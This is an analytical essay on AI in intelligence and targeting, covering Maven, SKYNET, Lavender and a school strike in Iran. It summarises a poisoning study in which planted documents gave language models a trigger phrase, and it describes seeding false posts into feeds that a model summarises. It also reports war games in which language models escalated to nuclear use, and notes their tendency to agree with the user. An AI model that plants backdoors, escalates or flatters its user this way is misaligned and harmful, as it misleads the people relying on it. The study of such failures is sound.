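Accuracy also depends on how fine a distinction the user needs. Pierson considers the technology mature for detecting change in an area and tracking objects over time. In one of Pierson's examples, software tracked a container ship after suspicious activity had made it a vessel of interest. Knowing that an object is a tank is enough for many analytic purposes, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Both Russia and Ukraine use T-72s, so labelling a vehicle too broadly could get a friendly crew killed. Pierson adds that armies modify their equipment and practise deception, so a model trained only once quickly goes out of date.

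The hardest version of the task is running the software on the weapon itself. Manson says that automatic target recognition on drones has not succeeded so far. Versions trained on pictures of Chinese warships could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but the algorithms arrived late and were difficult to fit to many kinds of drone. Some planners accept weaker software at sea because they assume civilian ships would have left the war zone. Almost everything still there would then be hostile, and with such a high base rate of real targets, they expect a poor classifier to do little harm. This argument depends on the merchant ships having left, and a ship like the Orsa would be an exception.

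### How Maven combines data and proposes targets

The Maven Smart System grew out of this work on imagery. Palantir built it to show staff, on a single map, information that used to sit on separate screens. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, according to CSIS. These sources range from satellite intelligence and reports on the readiness of friendly units to social media posts (Breaking Defense, 2025).

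The system's computer-vision software scans satellite or drone images and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a known type of object. An analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label. A user can then select the object, and the software lists the aircraft or guns that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once a person approves, the system sends the target and the firing order to the artillery unit, and staff watch the result through the same sensors.

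According to CSIS, language models let users ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and propose courses of action. One language-model tool handles requests to share intelligence with allies and looks up the disclosure policy. Manson says the models speed up the steps between finding a target and deciding about it, but do not find the targets themselves.

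Showing everything on one map could make independent review much easier. An analyst who doubts a yellow box can look for a radar return or an intercept from the same place without leaving the screen. People used to copy targets between spreadsheets and slides, which then stopped matching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, say such mismatches can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops.

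But the old handovers also made several people look at each target. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. A map that merges many feeds can also hide how few of them are independent, for example when versions of one model labelled both the satellite picture and the drone video. The display would need to show each mark's source as well as its location.

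The next step is for software agents to draw up the target options. These are programs that carry out several steps of a task without a person directing each one. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such tool. "Within seconds" is a goal for the tool's speed. A test of its quality would compare its options with those of an experienced planning staff on the same problem and count how often it left out the option the staff judged best.

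### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Advocates most often cite the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS quotes this assessment, which originally came from CSET, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022. The corps's first experiment with the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

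This comparison is much better evidence than a user count because it sets the system against a known human performance, but it has limits. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas the Maven result, according to CSIS, came from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. The 20 people do not include the engineers who kept the software running or the people who labelled its training images. The comparison covers only the amount of work done, so it does not show whether the 20 chose wrong targets more or less often than the 2,000.

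The saving in staff also means less human attention for each target, about a hundredth as much if a hundredth of the people handle the same number of targets in the same time. Much of the old effort was clerical. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, his figures mean that 2,000 people spent as much time on analysis as 60 people would full-time. A cell of 20 would have only a third of that analytic time, even if the software had removed all the clerical work. Cukor was probably speaking loosely, but his figures suggest that the new cell spent less time on judgement as well as on clerical work.

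Maven did similar work in a real war after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The corps passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The officer may have been right every time, since many of the objects were tanks in open country. But those clicks don't measure the software's accuracy, because they record only that a person agreed. If developers trained the next version on the accepted labels, it would learn any mistakes the officer had let through.

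Other widely repeated figures are weaker because they don't measure whether the targets were right. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that AI turns processes of hours or days into seconds. Officials have also pointed to the system's spread. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and NATO (2026) announced that its version reached full technical operational capability in June 2026.

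### Summaries and machine-written reports

Analysts also want software to read hundreds of reports and tell them what matters. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested a similar skill in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from four popular AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Sourcing was the most common weakness, and 31 percent of answers had missing, misleading or wrong attributions. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20 percent.

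Those assistants searched the open web, and the study did not compare them with people answering the same questions against a deadline. Models have improved since then, but this type of failure still matters because a summary with a good sentence and the wrong source would pass most quick reviews. In an intelligence report, it matters a great deal whether a claim about the Orsa's cargo came from an intercepted call or from a blog that was guessing. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes by opening a handful of the cited documents, without forming a view on the overall assessment.

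Two US agencies have issued products without a human author. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) frames some of its imagery products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, described the practice in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* (June 2025) and said the products' readers include the president. The frame, which software generates from information about the product, shows whether software only distributed the product or also interpreted the image.

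This label is sensible, but it would be more useful with an error rate. Readers learn that no person touched the product, but not how much caution that calls for. If NGA had counted how often its software miscounted ships in port in similar pictures, it could print that number next to the warning. Whitworth thought people should still double-check products used for targeting, warning and safe navigation. NGA's new director has since promised a blueprint for becoming an "AI first" organisation, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

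The CIA's first machine-generated report, which Semafor described as written without humans, is harder to evaluate because neither Semafor nor Defense One describes its subject. Judging by Defense One's account, the agency seems to have produced it during 2025. If the report summarised foreign press coverage of a harvest, it was close to what NGA already does with pictures, but no public test supports using AI to judge a government's intentions. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards, and he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

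An agency could test AI-written reports by mixing them with analysts' reports on the same questions and asking experienced readers to grade them without knowing which were which. The readers would probably give higher grades to fluent writing, so the agency would also have to keep the reports and grade their claims again once the facts were known.

### Forecasting

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't:

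Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

*N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability and *o* is the outcome, and a lower score is better. Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that the armed group will fire a missile this month. If it does, the analyst scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25. ODNI's verbal bands are too wide for this kind of scoring. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so a forecast of "likely" could score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20 if the event happens. An agency that wants to score its analysts has to record a numerical probability as well.

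The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main public comparison of human and AI forecasting. People and language models forecast events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, and 0.101 for the best language model. Those scores are equivalent to missing by about 28 and 32 percentage points on every question. The institute projected that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028, so the gap may already have closed.

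Even a model that matched superforecasters on such questions would not necessarily be good at warning, because the Brier score is a poor measure for rare events. Suppose an attack happens on 1 day in 100. A forecaster who says 1 percent every day scores 0.0099 but gives no useful warning. Another says 30 percent on the day of the attack and on five quiet days, and zero on the rest, and scores 0.0094. The scores are nearly identical, but a garrison commander would much rather have the second forecaster. An agency testing a warning tool should therefore also count the tool's correct warnings and false alarms.

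The US-led coalition in Afghanistan field-tested an AI tool for warning of attacks while withdrawing the troops its informant network depended on. The tool began operating in late 2020, and the American withdrawal ended the test in 2021, according to *Raven Sentry*, an article in the US Army War College's journal by a participant in the experiment. A few months is a short time to judge a warning system. Even in a longer trial, a correct warning would be recorded as a false alarm if it led a commander to reinforce a town and the attackers then stayed away.

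### Generating alternative explanations

ODNI's standards require analysts to consider plausible alternatives, and a language model can produce ten for the Orsa in a few seconds. Of all the tasks, generating alternatives seems to have the weakest public evidence. A test could take old cases in which the first accepted explanation turned out to be wrong, give the model and a group of analysts the evidence available at the time, and check whether each listed the true explanation. This would be better than counting the alternatives, because a model can always add more.

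An agency testing AI on past intelligence questions would need cases that never became public, and enough of them to tell skill from luck. A language model would get famous cases right from memory, because its training data covers them many times. In 2002, for example, most US agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for rockets.

The test should also ask the model for a way to tell the explanations apart. A reviewer given ten innocent reasons for the Orsa's silence, with no way to check them, may reasonably dismiss the list as padding. One suggested check, such as whether the ship's draught when it left port fits the weight of a cargo of steel pipe, would be more useful than nine of those reasons. Testers should not tell the model which explanation the analyst favours, because a model that agrees too readily with its user may offer weak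 alternatives that are easy to dismiss.

### Advice in a crisis

Several research teams have tested language models in war games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played in teams, with language models that simulated such teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices, which makes it a doubtful guide to how a cautious foreign leader would react.

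In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. One model was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

The 95 percent figure from Payne's games is not a forecast. The models played heads of state, while the software that armed forces are trying out advises officers who can ignore it. The games had no human players for comparison, and people might also escalate more in a game where nobody dies than a real government would. The rules of a game also affect how often players escalate. Nobody can score the choices as right or wrong, because a threat that looks reckless in one crisis might have prevented a war in another.

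Comparisons within a single game are more informative. If the same model escalates more when it has a deadline, an officer who types "we have two hours" may get different advice from one who doesn't, even in the same crisis. Manson says developers can have a model check its answer before showing it. That would catch some slips, but a model that has misjudged the adversary is likely to approve its own answer. A headquarters would most need to know whether officers decide better or worse with a model's advice than without it, and none of these games tested that. Cadets changed their minds after each new piece of advice, which is a reason to run that test before a crisis.

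### Late answers and planted data

Unlike benchmark questions, real intelligence questions may not be answered for years, if ever. The way answers are obtained can also distort measured accuracy. For example, a navy that boards only the ships its software flags doesn't learn what the other ships carry. Checking a sample of unflagged ships would mean boarding those too, which is practical only where boarding is cheap and legal. A strike may destroy the evidence needed to check the judgement behind it.

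Opponents also try to cause errors. An army can put up wooden tanks or weld a frame over real ones, and a smuggler can broadcast a false position. Retraining helps with tricks developers have already seen, but it takes time and labelled pictures, and Pierson says that secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need.

An opponent can also tamper with the data used to train AI models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training data of language models so that a particular phrase would make the models produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) or 13 billion, even though the larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Gibberish is easy to notice,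 and a subtle bias in how a model describes one country's navy might need far more planted text. Still, a state that publishes thousands of web pages a day has the means to try.

The simplest way to attack a system is to put false information into the data it takes in every day. Maven takes in social media posts, which an opponent can write for free. Suppose someone posts a photograph of missile canisters with a false claim that they are aboard the Orsa, and forty accounts copy it. A language model summarising the posts might report that many sources agree. Human analysts also fall for this, but they may notice signs of copying, such as the same spelling mistake in all forty posts.

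The Pentagon has not always checked the data entering its systems. Its inspector general audited Advana, a data platform run by the same office as Maven. MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues* reported that the office had connected 78 of 387 source systems without a data-sharing agreement and had no checks that incoming data was accurate and complete. The office rejected 10 of the inspector general's 12 recommendations. The source systems were ordinary administrative ones that nobody was known to be attacking. Auditors of the feeds behind a targeting map would have to check the same things, and also who outside the government can write to each feed.

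## Automated choice of whom and what to watch

Accuracy tests cover the pictures and calls that an agency has collected. Mistakes made earlier, when people or software choose which pictures to take and whose calls to record, are harder to find. A reviewer may come across a wrong label in a file, but has nothing to review if no satellite photographed the ship.

### How one signal directs the next

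A radar satellite can scan a wide strip of sea at night and through cloud, but a ship may show up as little more than a bright smudge. A camera satellite can show the crates on the deck, but it covers a narrower strip and needs daylight and a clear sky. Software can find the smudges in the radar images, discard those that match ships broadcasting their position, predict where the others will be when a camera satellite next passes, and request a picture of each. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that the US Air Force has experimented with "predictive sensor tasking" of this general kind, using live data feeds.

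If the Orsa makes 12 knots, then 20 minutes after the radar detected it, the ship is somewhere in a circle with a radius of 4 nautical miles, or about 50 square nautical miles of sea. After two hours the circle covers about 1,800 square nautical miles, so a collection manager who takes that long to approve the cue has made the search area 36 times larger than it was at 20 minutes. If the cue is false, the navy gets a picture of a fishing boat, and the main loss is the picture it could have taken instead. A manager can limit that loss by capping the software's share of each pass, say at 30 pictures out of 40.

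Software selects people for interception in a similar way. A program scores each selector, which is a phone number, email address or other identifier. The agency then "tasks" the highest-scoring selectors, meaning it starts collecting their communications.

Scores also determine the order in which analysts read incoming messages. An analyst who can read 50 messages a shift sees the top 25 percent of a queue of 200, but only the top 2.5 percent of a queue of 2,000. As the queue grows, the agency in effect raises its threshold for suspicion without anyone deciding to, and a message that an analyst would have read on a quiet day goes unread on a busy one.

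### SKYNET

The most detailed public example is SKYNET, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. The Intercept (2015) published two presentations about it that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The NSA was looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, and had reason to, since the CIA had found Osama bin Laden partly by tracking a courier's phone.

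One presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists what the software looked for in records from Pakistani phone companies. It searched for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and checked whom they called on arrival. It also looked for people who only received calls, often changed handset or SIM card, kept switching off their phones, travelled overnight or visited airports. Many drivers, traders and students must have fitted parts of this description.

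The NSA's other presentation, *Skynet courier detection via machine learning*, describes how the agency trained and tested the software. The agency had the phones of only seven known couriers. For each courier, the analysts trained the software on the other six and on phones drawn at random, then checked how highly it scored the one left out. They assumed that every randomly drawn phone belonged to someone innocent.

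The first detector measured how similar each phone was to the average courier, and it did badly. The second was a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. To get more examples, the analysts then searched the NSA's reports for the word "courier" and added the phones that showed "interesting" travel patterns. The table gives each detector's false alarm rate at the setting where it missed half of the couriers, and the number of false alarms that rate would imply across all 55 million phones in the search.

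| Detector | False alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged out of 55 million | Top 500 phones that the NSA was already watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 27.5 million | 0.64 expected |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with phones from NSA reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

Critics cite the figure of 99,000 innocent phones flagged, which Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives in its account of an investigation by Ars Technica UK. The multiplication is correct, but it uses the weaker of the two random forests. The better one would have flagged about 4,400 innocent phones. Even so, if 100 couriers had been active, it would have found 50 of them, and only about 1 flag in 90 would have been right.

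Even the 4,400 figure is rough, because a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent on 100,000 test phones means only about eight false alarms. With so few, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. "Half of the couriers" means three or four people. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that there were too few known terrorists to train or test such a model, and that the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The NSA did leave each courier out of training in turn, but the slides do not show that it also kept the innocent test phones separate from the training phones. If it didn't, the measured false alarm rate would be lower than the true one.

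The number of people the software exposed also depends on how far down the list anyone went. The NSA's analysts examined the top 500 phones. If they had stopped there, they would have flagged at most 500 innocent people and found at most half of the couriers.

The best-known person on the list is Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden. The software's highest-scoring phone on the route between Peshawar and Lahore was probably his. A slide labeled him a member of al-Qaeda without giving evidence, and he denied it. He already had a number on a terrorist watch list, so the accusation seems to have come before the score.

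Zaidan may well have moved like a courier, as the software indicated, because a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to visit some of the same people. Phone records could not show why he went, but other evidence could have. Al-Qaeda letters that US forces captured in 2011 discuss Zaidan as a journalist planning a documentary, and in one of them bin Laden worried that someone might be following journalists like Zaidan to find the group.

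### Whether a flag could kill

The Intercept noted that the US identified drone targets partly from phone data, and that Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had said "we kill people based on metadata". But neither presentation shows that a SKYNET score put anyone on a strike list. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that the US probably used such tools as one of several sources for analysts and commanders, in which case a flag led to more analysis. The presentation that lists the travel and phone patterns partly supports this, since it includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritizes the software's travel reports. Popular Science acknowledges that nobody outside the NSA knows what the agency did with the results.

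This is a good reply to the claim that an algorithm chose whom to kill, but a weaker one on surveillance, because "more analysis" of a person means studying where they go and whom they call. The human reviewer also worked mainly from travel reports, which came from the same phone records as the score. Those records could not show that the traveller was a reporter, but other evidence, such as Zaidan's published interviews, could.

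Just Security adds that uncertainty remains even when several people handle the information. The software's identification of a phone as a courier's is uncertain, the analyst is unsure who is carrying it, and the commander is unsure whether that person is a lawful target. If each step passes on a conclusion without the uncertainty behind it, the commander may be far more confident than the evidence allows.

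### Why the record seems to confirm the software

Most of the threats an agency finds will be where its software directs it to look. Suppose 1,000 ships a month leave each of two ports, and 20 from each port are smuggling weapons. The software wrongly favours the first port, so the navy inspects 450 ships from there and 50 from the second. On average it finds nine smugglers from the first port and one from the second. If developers retrain the software on those ten cases, it will learn that nine out of ten smugglers come from the first port. The navy will then inspect even more ships from there, and will still miss about 30 smugglers a month.

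A careful developer would notice that both ports had the same hit rate, 1 in 50. But once inspections at the second port stop, it has no hit rate, and the developer can no longer use the data to correct the mistake. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017), a review of research on predicting terrorism, lists "recursive" problems with this sort of software alongside practical and statistical ones.

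SKYNET's tests had the same weakness. The NSA took the 21 phones it was already watching as a sign that the software was on the right track. That is 33 times what chance would produce, so the software had clearly learned something, but it may have been either what couriers do or whom the NSA tended to watch. If Zaidan's phone was among the 21, the test counted an apparent mistake as a success. An undiscovered courier in the top 500 would not have counted as one. The extra training phones made this worse, because the analysts had picked them for their travel patterns and then taught the software that couriers travel.

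The method could also spread a mistake about one person to others. The presentation that lists the travel and phone patterns also includes instructions for analysts to look for phones present at common meeting places, check their contacts, and repeat the procedure with the phones they find. If each phone leads to three more, three rounds increase the total from one phone to 40. One of the suspicious traits on the list is being one or two calls away from a phone the NSA already watches, so a decision to watch one person makes everyone that person calls look more suspicious.

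### Looking where the software does not point

The remedy is to collect on a small random sample regardless of the scores. The navy could set aside 25 of its 500 monthly inspections for ships chosen at random. That makes 300 ships a year, and if 1 percent of the ships the software passes over carry weapons, the navy should find about three. If it finds none, the true rate is probably below 1 percent.

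The navy should also record why it inspected each ship so that it can correct for its own choices. In the example, it inspected 45 percent of ships from the first port and found 9 smugglers, and it inspected 5 percent from the second and found 1. Dividing the smugglers found by the share inspected gives 9 ÷ 0.45 = 20 and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, the true number for each port. The second estimate is unreliable because a single case counts for 20. If the navy inspected no ships from a port, it could not make an estimate at all, so it should inspect a few at random from every port.

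Random collection works much less well on people. If 50 couriers were hiding among 55 million phones, the NSA would have had to study about 1.1 million phones chosen at random to expect to find one of them. That intrusion on people it had no reason to suspect would be hard to justify.

Agencies can learn about missed people without watching anyone new by using cases that reach them some other way. When an informant or an ally identifies a courier, analysts can look up the score the software had given that phone beforehand. They would learn more about SKYNET's misses from thirty such cases than from its seven test couriers. The agency would have to keep old scores or phone records to do this, which would itself intrude on privacy. The cases would also over-represent the kind of courier whom informants know.

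### What the agencies' reviewers have documented

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 report by the London campaign group Privacy International, concludes that British agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify intelligence targets. According to the report, they do so almost entirely in secret and with few guardrails, because the government exempts them from many rules. The researchers had to piece this together from leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' speeches. The study is therefore good evidence of the secrecy but much weaker evidence of how any particular tool selects people.

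The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which authorises and inspects the use of surveillance powers in Britain, can see secret files. In its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), IPCO says its inspectors now use a framework for spotting AI that could increase the scale, speed or depth of intrusion. The framework covers tools that support applications for surveillance and tools that analyse the results. The report describes how IPCO will look for such AI but gives no findings on automated selection.

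IPCO's capacity is also under strain. Applications for communications data, such as records of who called whom, rose by 31.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, while IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4 percent. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. It can also have trouble getting information. In 2023 the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, and released them only in September 2024.

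The closest official text on the feedback problem is *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), a list of questions from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, the experts who advise the commissioner. The questions cover whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers further collection, whether results go straight into retraining or into data that the same model will later collect from, and whether there is too much output for people to inspect. These are the right questions, and SKYNET would have done poorly on several of them. But the aid is guidance, not IPCO policy, so agencies don't have to answer them.

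The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, examined the agencies' bulk datasets, in which most of the information concerns people whom the agencies are not investigating and never will. Many of the problems it found came from weak technical management and weak control over who had looked at what. The agencies are now building software that allows access to the data only while the permission for it lasts. CTIVD's *Voortgangsrapportage III*, a progress report on the 2017 intelligence law, included a spot check of automated data analysis, and CTIVD (2021) reviewed automated tools for searching open sources. According to AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85* (2026), a note from the Dutch domestic intelligence service, the committee has since studied how the agencies filter bulk interception.

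Canada's intelligence reviewer, NSIRA, has begun examining AI use while some of the tools are still new. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) announced a study of how departments define, use and govern AI, with access to everything except cabinet confidences. NSIRA's *Review of the Communications Security Establishment’s Targeting Activities* (2026) opened a second inquiry into how the country's signals agency chooses its targets. Canada's security service planned to pilot AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). During a pilot, a reviewer can ask for error counts before staff depend on the tool.

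The US public still learns about these systems mostly through leaks. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about SKYNET, and the inspector general's evaluation of Maven is classified.

These reviewers exist mainly to stop agencies from watching people unlawfully. An inspector who reads a sample of approved applications may well notice a journalist like Zaidan, but will not see the courier whom nobody applied to watch. Agencies therefore have to measure their own misses, but they have little incentive to do so because no one else can see them.

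### How much review a cue needs

The case for light review is strong when sensors are pointed at ships, vehicles and empty places. A false cue wastes a picture, delay makes the search much harder, and a person approving each cue would have little to judge by except the smudge that prompted it. People can set the quotas, keep the random sample going and read the results each month. But a person should approve any cue that sends a drone close to a border or points a weapons radar at a warship, because either can look like the start of an attack.

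Light review might seem justified for people too, because the threshold for a second look is lower. A program can compare travel patterns without anyone reading them, but an analyst who checks every flag has to read the private records of many innocent people. IPCO's advisers ask in their aid whether human inspection of data is "minimal and feasible", so they treat review as an intrusion that needs its own justification. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), whose framework the aid builds on, ask instead what extra intrusion the automated processing itself causes.

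Surveillance harms people even when no action follows from it. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) said that treating Zaidan's newsgathering as evidence of terrorism could chill the work of reporters in Pakistan, who routinely interview militants. Sources stop calling a reporter when they suspect that the reporter's phone could be used to identify them. A lower false alarm rate would not remove this harm, because it occurs even when the software is accurate.

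Analysts can also mistake a cue for evidence. US agencies shared the watch list that held Zaidan's number and over a million names. An analyst at another agency who finds a name on it may take this as independent confirmation, when both agencies are relying on the same phone records. The same could happen with the Orsa if a later report said the ship was "already under surveillance" without adding that the reason was nine hours of silence. Just Security raises the concern that associations found in phone data could, over time, replace the legal test of what a person has done.

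Software could reasonably rank selectors without human involvement, provided that a person approves before the agency starts collecting anyone's communications. That person should rely on evidence other than the score. In Zaidan's case, an internet search would have been enough to raise doubts about the software's result. Each cue should be labelled with its origin, so that a later reader sees "flagged by software from travel records" rather than "known suspect". It should also lapse after a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, unless someone has found independent support for it. Software like the Dutch agencies' permission system could enforce that deadline.

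## Lethal targeting in Gaza and Iran

An outdated or careless label does the most harm when it leads directly to a bombing. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, armed forces used software to build and process target lists much faster than staff could have by hand, and people approved the strikes in both wars. Most of what the public knows about those approvals comes from officers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

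### Three Israeli systems

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is the main account of the Israeli tools. It appeared in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with software that generated targets.

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers had trained it on known members, and it looked for people with similar habits, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The NSA's courier detector worked in much the same way. At its peak, Lavender listed about 37,000 people. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on where commanders set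 the threshold for counting someone as a militant.

Gospel recommended buildings, rather than people, as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day. The third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people already on a list and alerted the army when one of them entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb the house while he was inside.

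The officers also explained why the army turned to automation. In earlier wars, it had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and staff had assembled the evidence on each one by hand. After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, it began bombing junior members in their homes too, and there were tens of thousands of them, too many to research individually in a few weeks.

### Twenty seconds per name

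One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and of having "zero added value as a human". The armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake.

That check would catch a phone that a militant had passed to his sister, but not the other mistakes the officers described, such as flagging police and civil defence workers who communicated in similar ways to militants, militants' male relatives, and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. The officer was in a similar position to the invented reviewer who saw only the software's summary and rejected a tenth of the false flags.

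According to the officers, about two weeks into the war army staff checked a random sample of several hundred names from the list by hand and found that about 90 percent were right, and commanders then approved general use of the list. A random sample is a better test than the NSA gave its courier detector. But a 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed, and if the sample was 300 names, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The check also covered only the threshold in use that week. Lowering the threshold adds names with lower scores, so the error rate among the added names was probably higher.

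A 10 percent error rate also covers only the people on the list, so it is a poor guide to who dies when the army bombs family homes. The officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Suppose that 1,000 strikes on homes kill the listed men and an average of five civilians per strike, a figure invented for illustration. If 900 of the listed men were militants, the list was 90 percent accurate, but only 15 percent of the 6,000 dead were militants.

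"Where's Daddy?" added another source of error, because time passed between the alert and the bombing. The officers said that the air force sometimes destroyed a house after the man had left it. Someone approving names from the list could not have prevented this without a fresh check on the house just before the strike.

The length of the list did not force officers to work at this speed. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in under three working days. At five minutes each, 100 officers would need about four working days. Five minutes may still be too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, but an army that expects to fight for months has time for it. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system, without orders from above, because the number of attacks had fallen.

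### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions.

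Part of the disagreement is about words, since a database that combines sources and ranks the people in it could fit either description. The more important part is about what analysts did. The military described its rules and the officers described their work, so both accounts could be true if the rules required an independent examination but some units took only 20 seconds. Logs showing how long each file stayed open before an officer approved it would largely settle the matter, but the military has not released any.

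The six officers' testimony can establish that a practice existed where they worked, but not how common it was. If several of them served in the same unit, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent accounts would be. Officers troubled by what they saw may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. None of the six could say how many of the 37,000 people on the list the air force attacked, or how many of the dead had been listed by mistake.

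Other reporting supports the officers on one point. Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues (2024) used military records and interviews in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* to show that an order at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. That makes the officers more credible in general, but it is not evidence about the 20 seconds.

### Maven on the first day in Iran

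The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Before the war, planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and staff used the Maven Smart System to prepare the target lists. This work took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

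Reporters disagree about how much of the target selection AI did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times report is closer to Manson's account of the language models in Maven.

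According to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the armed forces mostly use AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites such as bases come from lists that the United States has compiled over decades. On that account, much of Maven's work before the war was sorting and ranking entries that people had written years earlier. A headquarters could then truthfully say that software recommended a target and that a person identified it, even if that person did so ten years before.

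### The school in Minab

One of the old entries was a compound in Minab, a town in southern Iran, belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, on land that was once part of the compound. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

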